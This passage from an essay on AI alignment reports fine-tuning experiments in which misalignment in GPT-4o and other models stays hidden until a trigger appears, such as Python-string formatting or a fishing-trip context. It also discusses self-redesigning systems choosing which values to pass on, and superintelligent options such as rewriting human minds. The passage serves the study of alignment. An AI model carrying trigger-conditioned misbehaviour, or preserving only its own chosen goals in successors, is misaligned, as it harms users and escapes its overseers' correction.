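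Mixing the good and bad examples hid much more of the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent good conversation gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 25 per cent of the time when asked to answer in Python strings. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. One model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

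These experiments test how much bad training survives later good training. The opposite could happen to a superintelligence that had learned to care about people, if later training rewarded it for profit, speed or winning. Wang and colleagues' finding that a few hundred examples can change a model's character is reassuring when the examples are good, but it also suggests that good character may be easy to lose.

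### Values in a system that redesigns itself

In all these experiments, people chose the training data and the models had no control over which traits they developed. A self-improving system would choose which of its traits to pass on. If people's welfare were one of its final goals, even with a tiny weight, it would usually have a reason to build successors with the same goal. It would not have that reason to preserve a habit of kindness that wasn't one of its final goals. For example, the apple-collecting system that kept gathering useless shields might have deleted that habit if it had been able to edit itself.

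Researchers can't easily tell from tests of present models whether a model has a kind goal or only a kind habit, because both produce the same answers as long as kindness earns rewards. Soares and Yudkowsky warn against assuming that a model which acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent nice. It may be choosing among a few options that all happen to suit people. A superintelligence could have options that no test has given a model, such as rewriting human minds or dismantling the Sun.

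Researchers could get closer to an answer by training a model to show concern for weaker parties and then letting it prepare the training data for its successor. They would reward each generation only for an unrelated skill and check after several generations whether the concern remained. If it disappeared, that would be a serious warning. If it lasted, the result would apply only to systems about as capable as those tested, in situations people knew how to set up.
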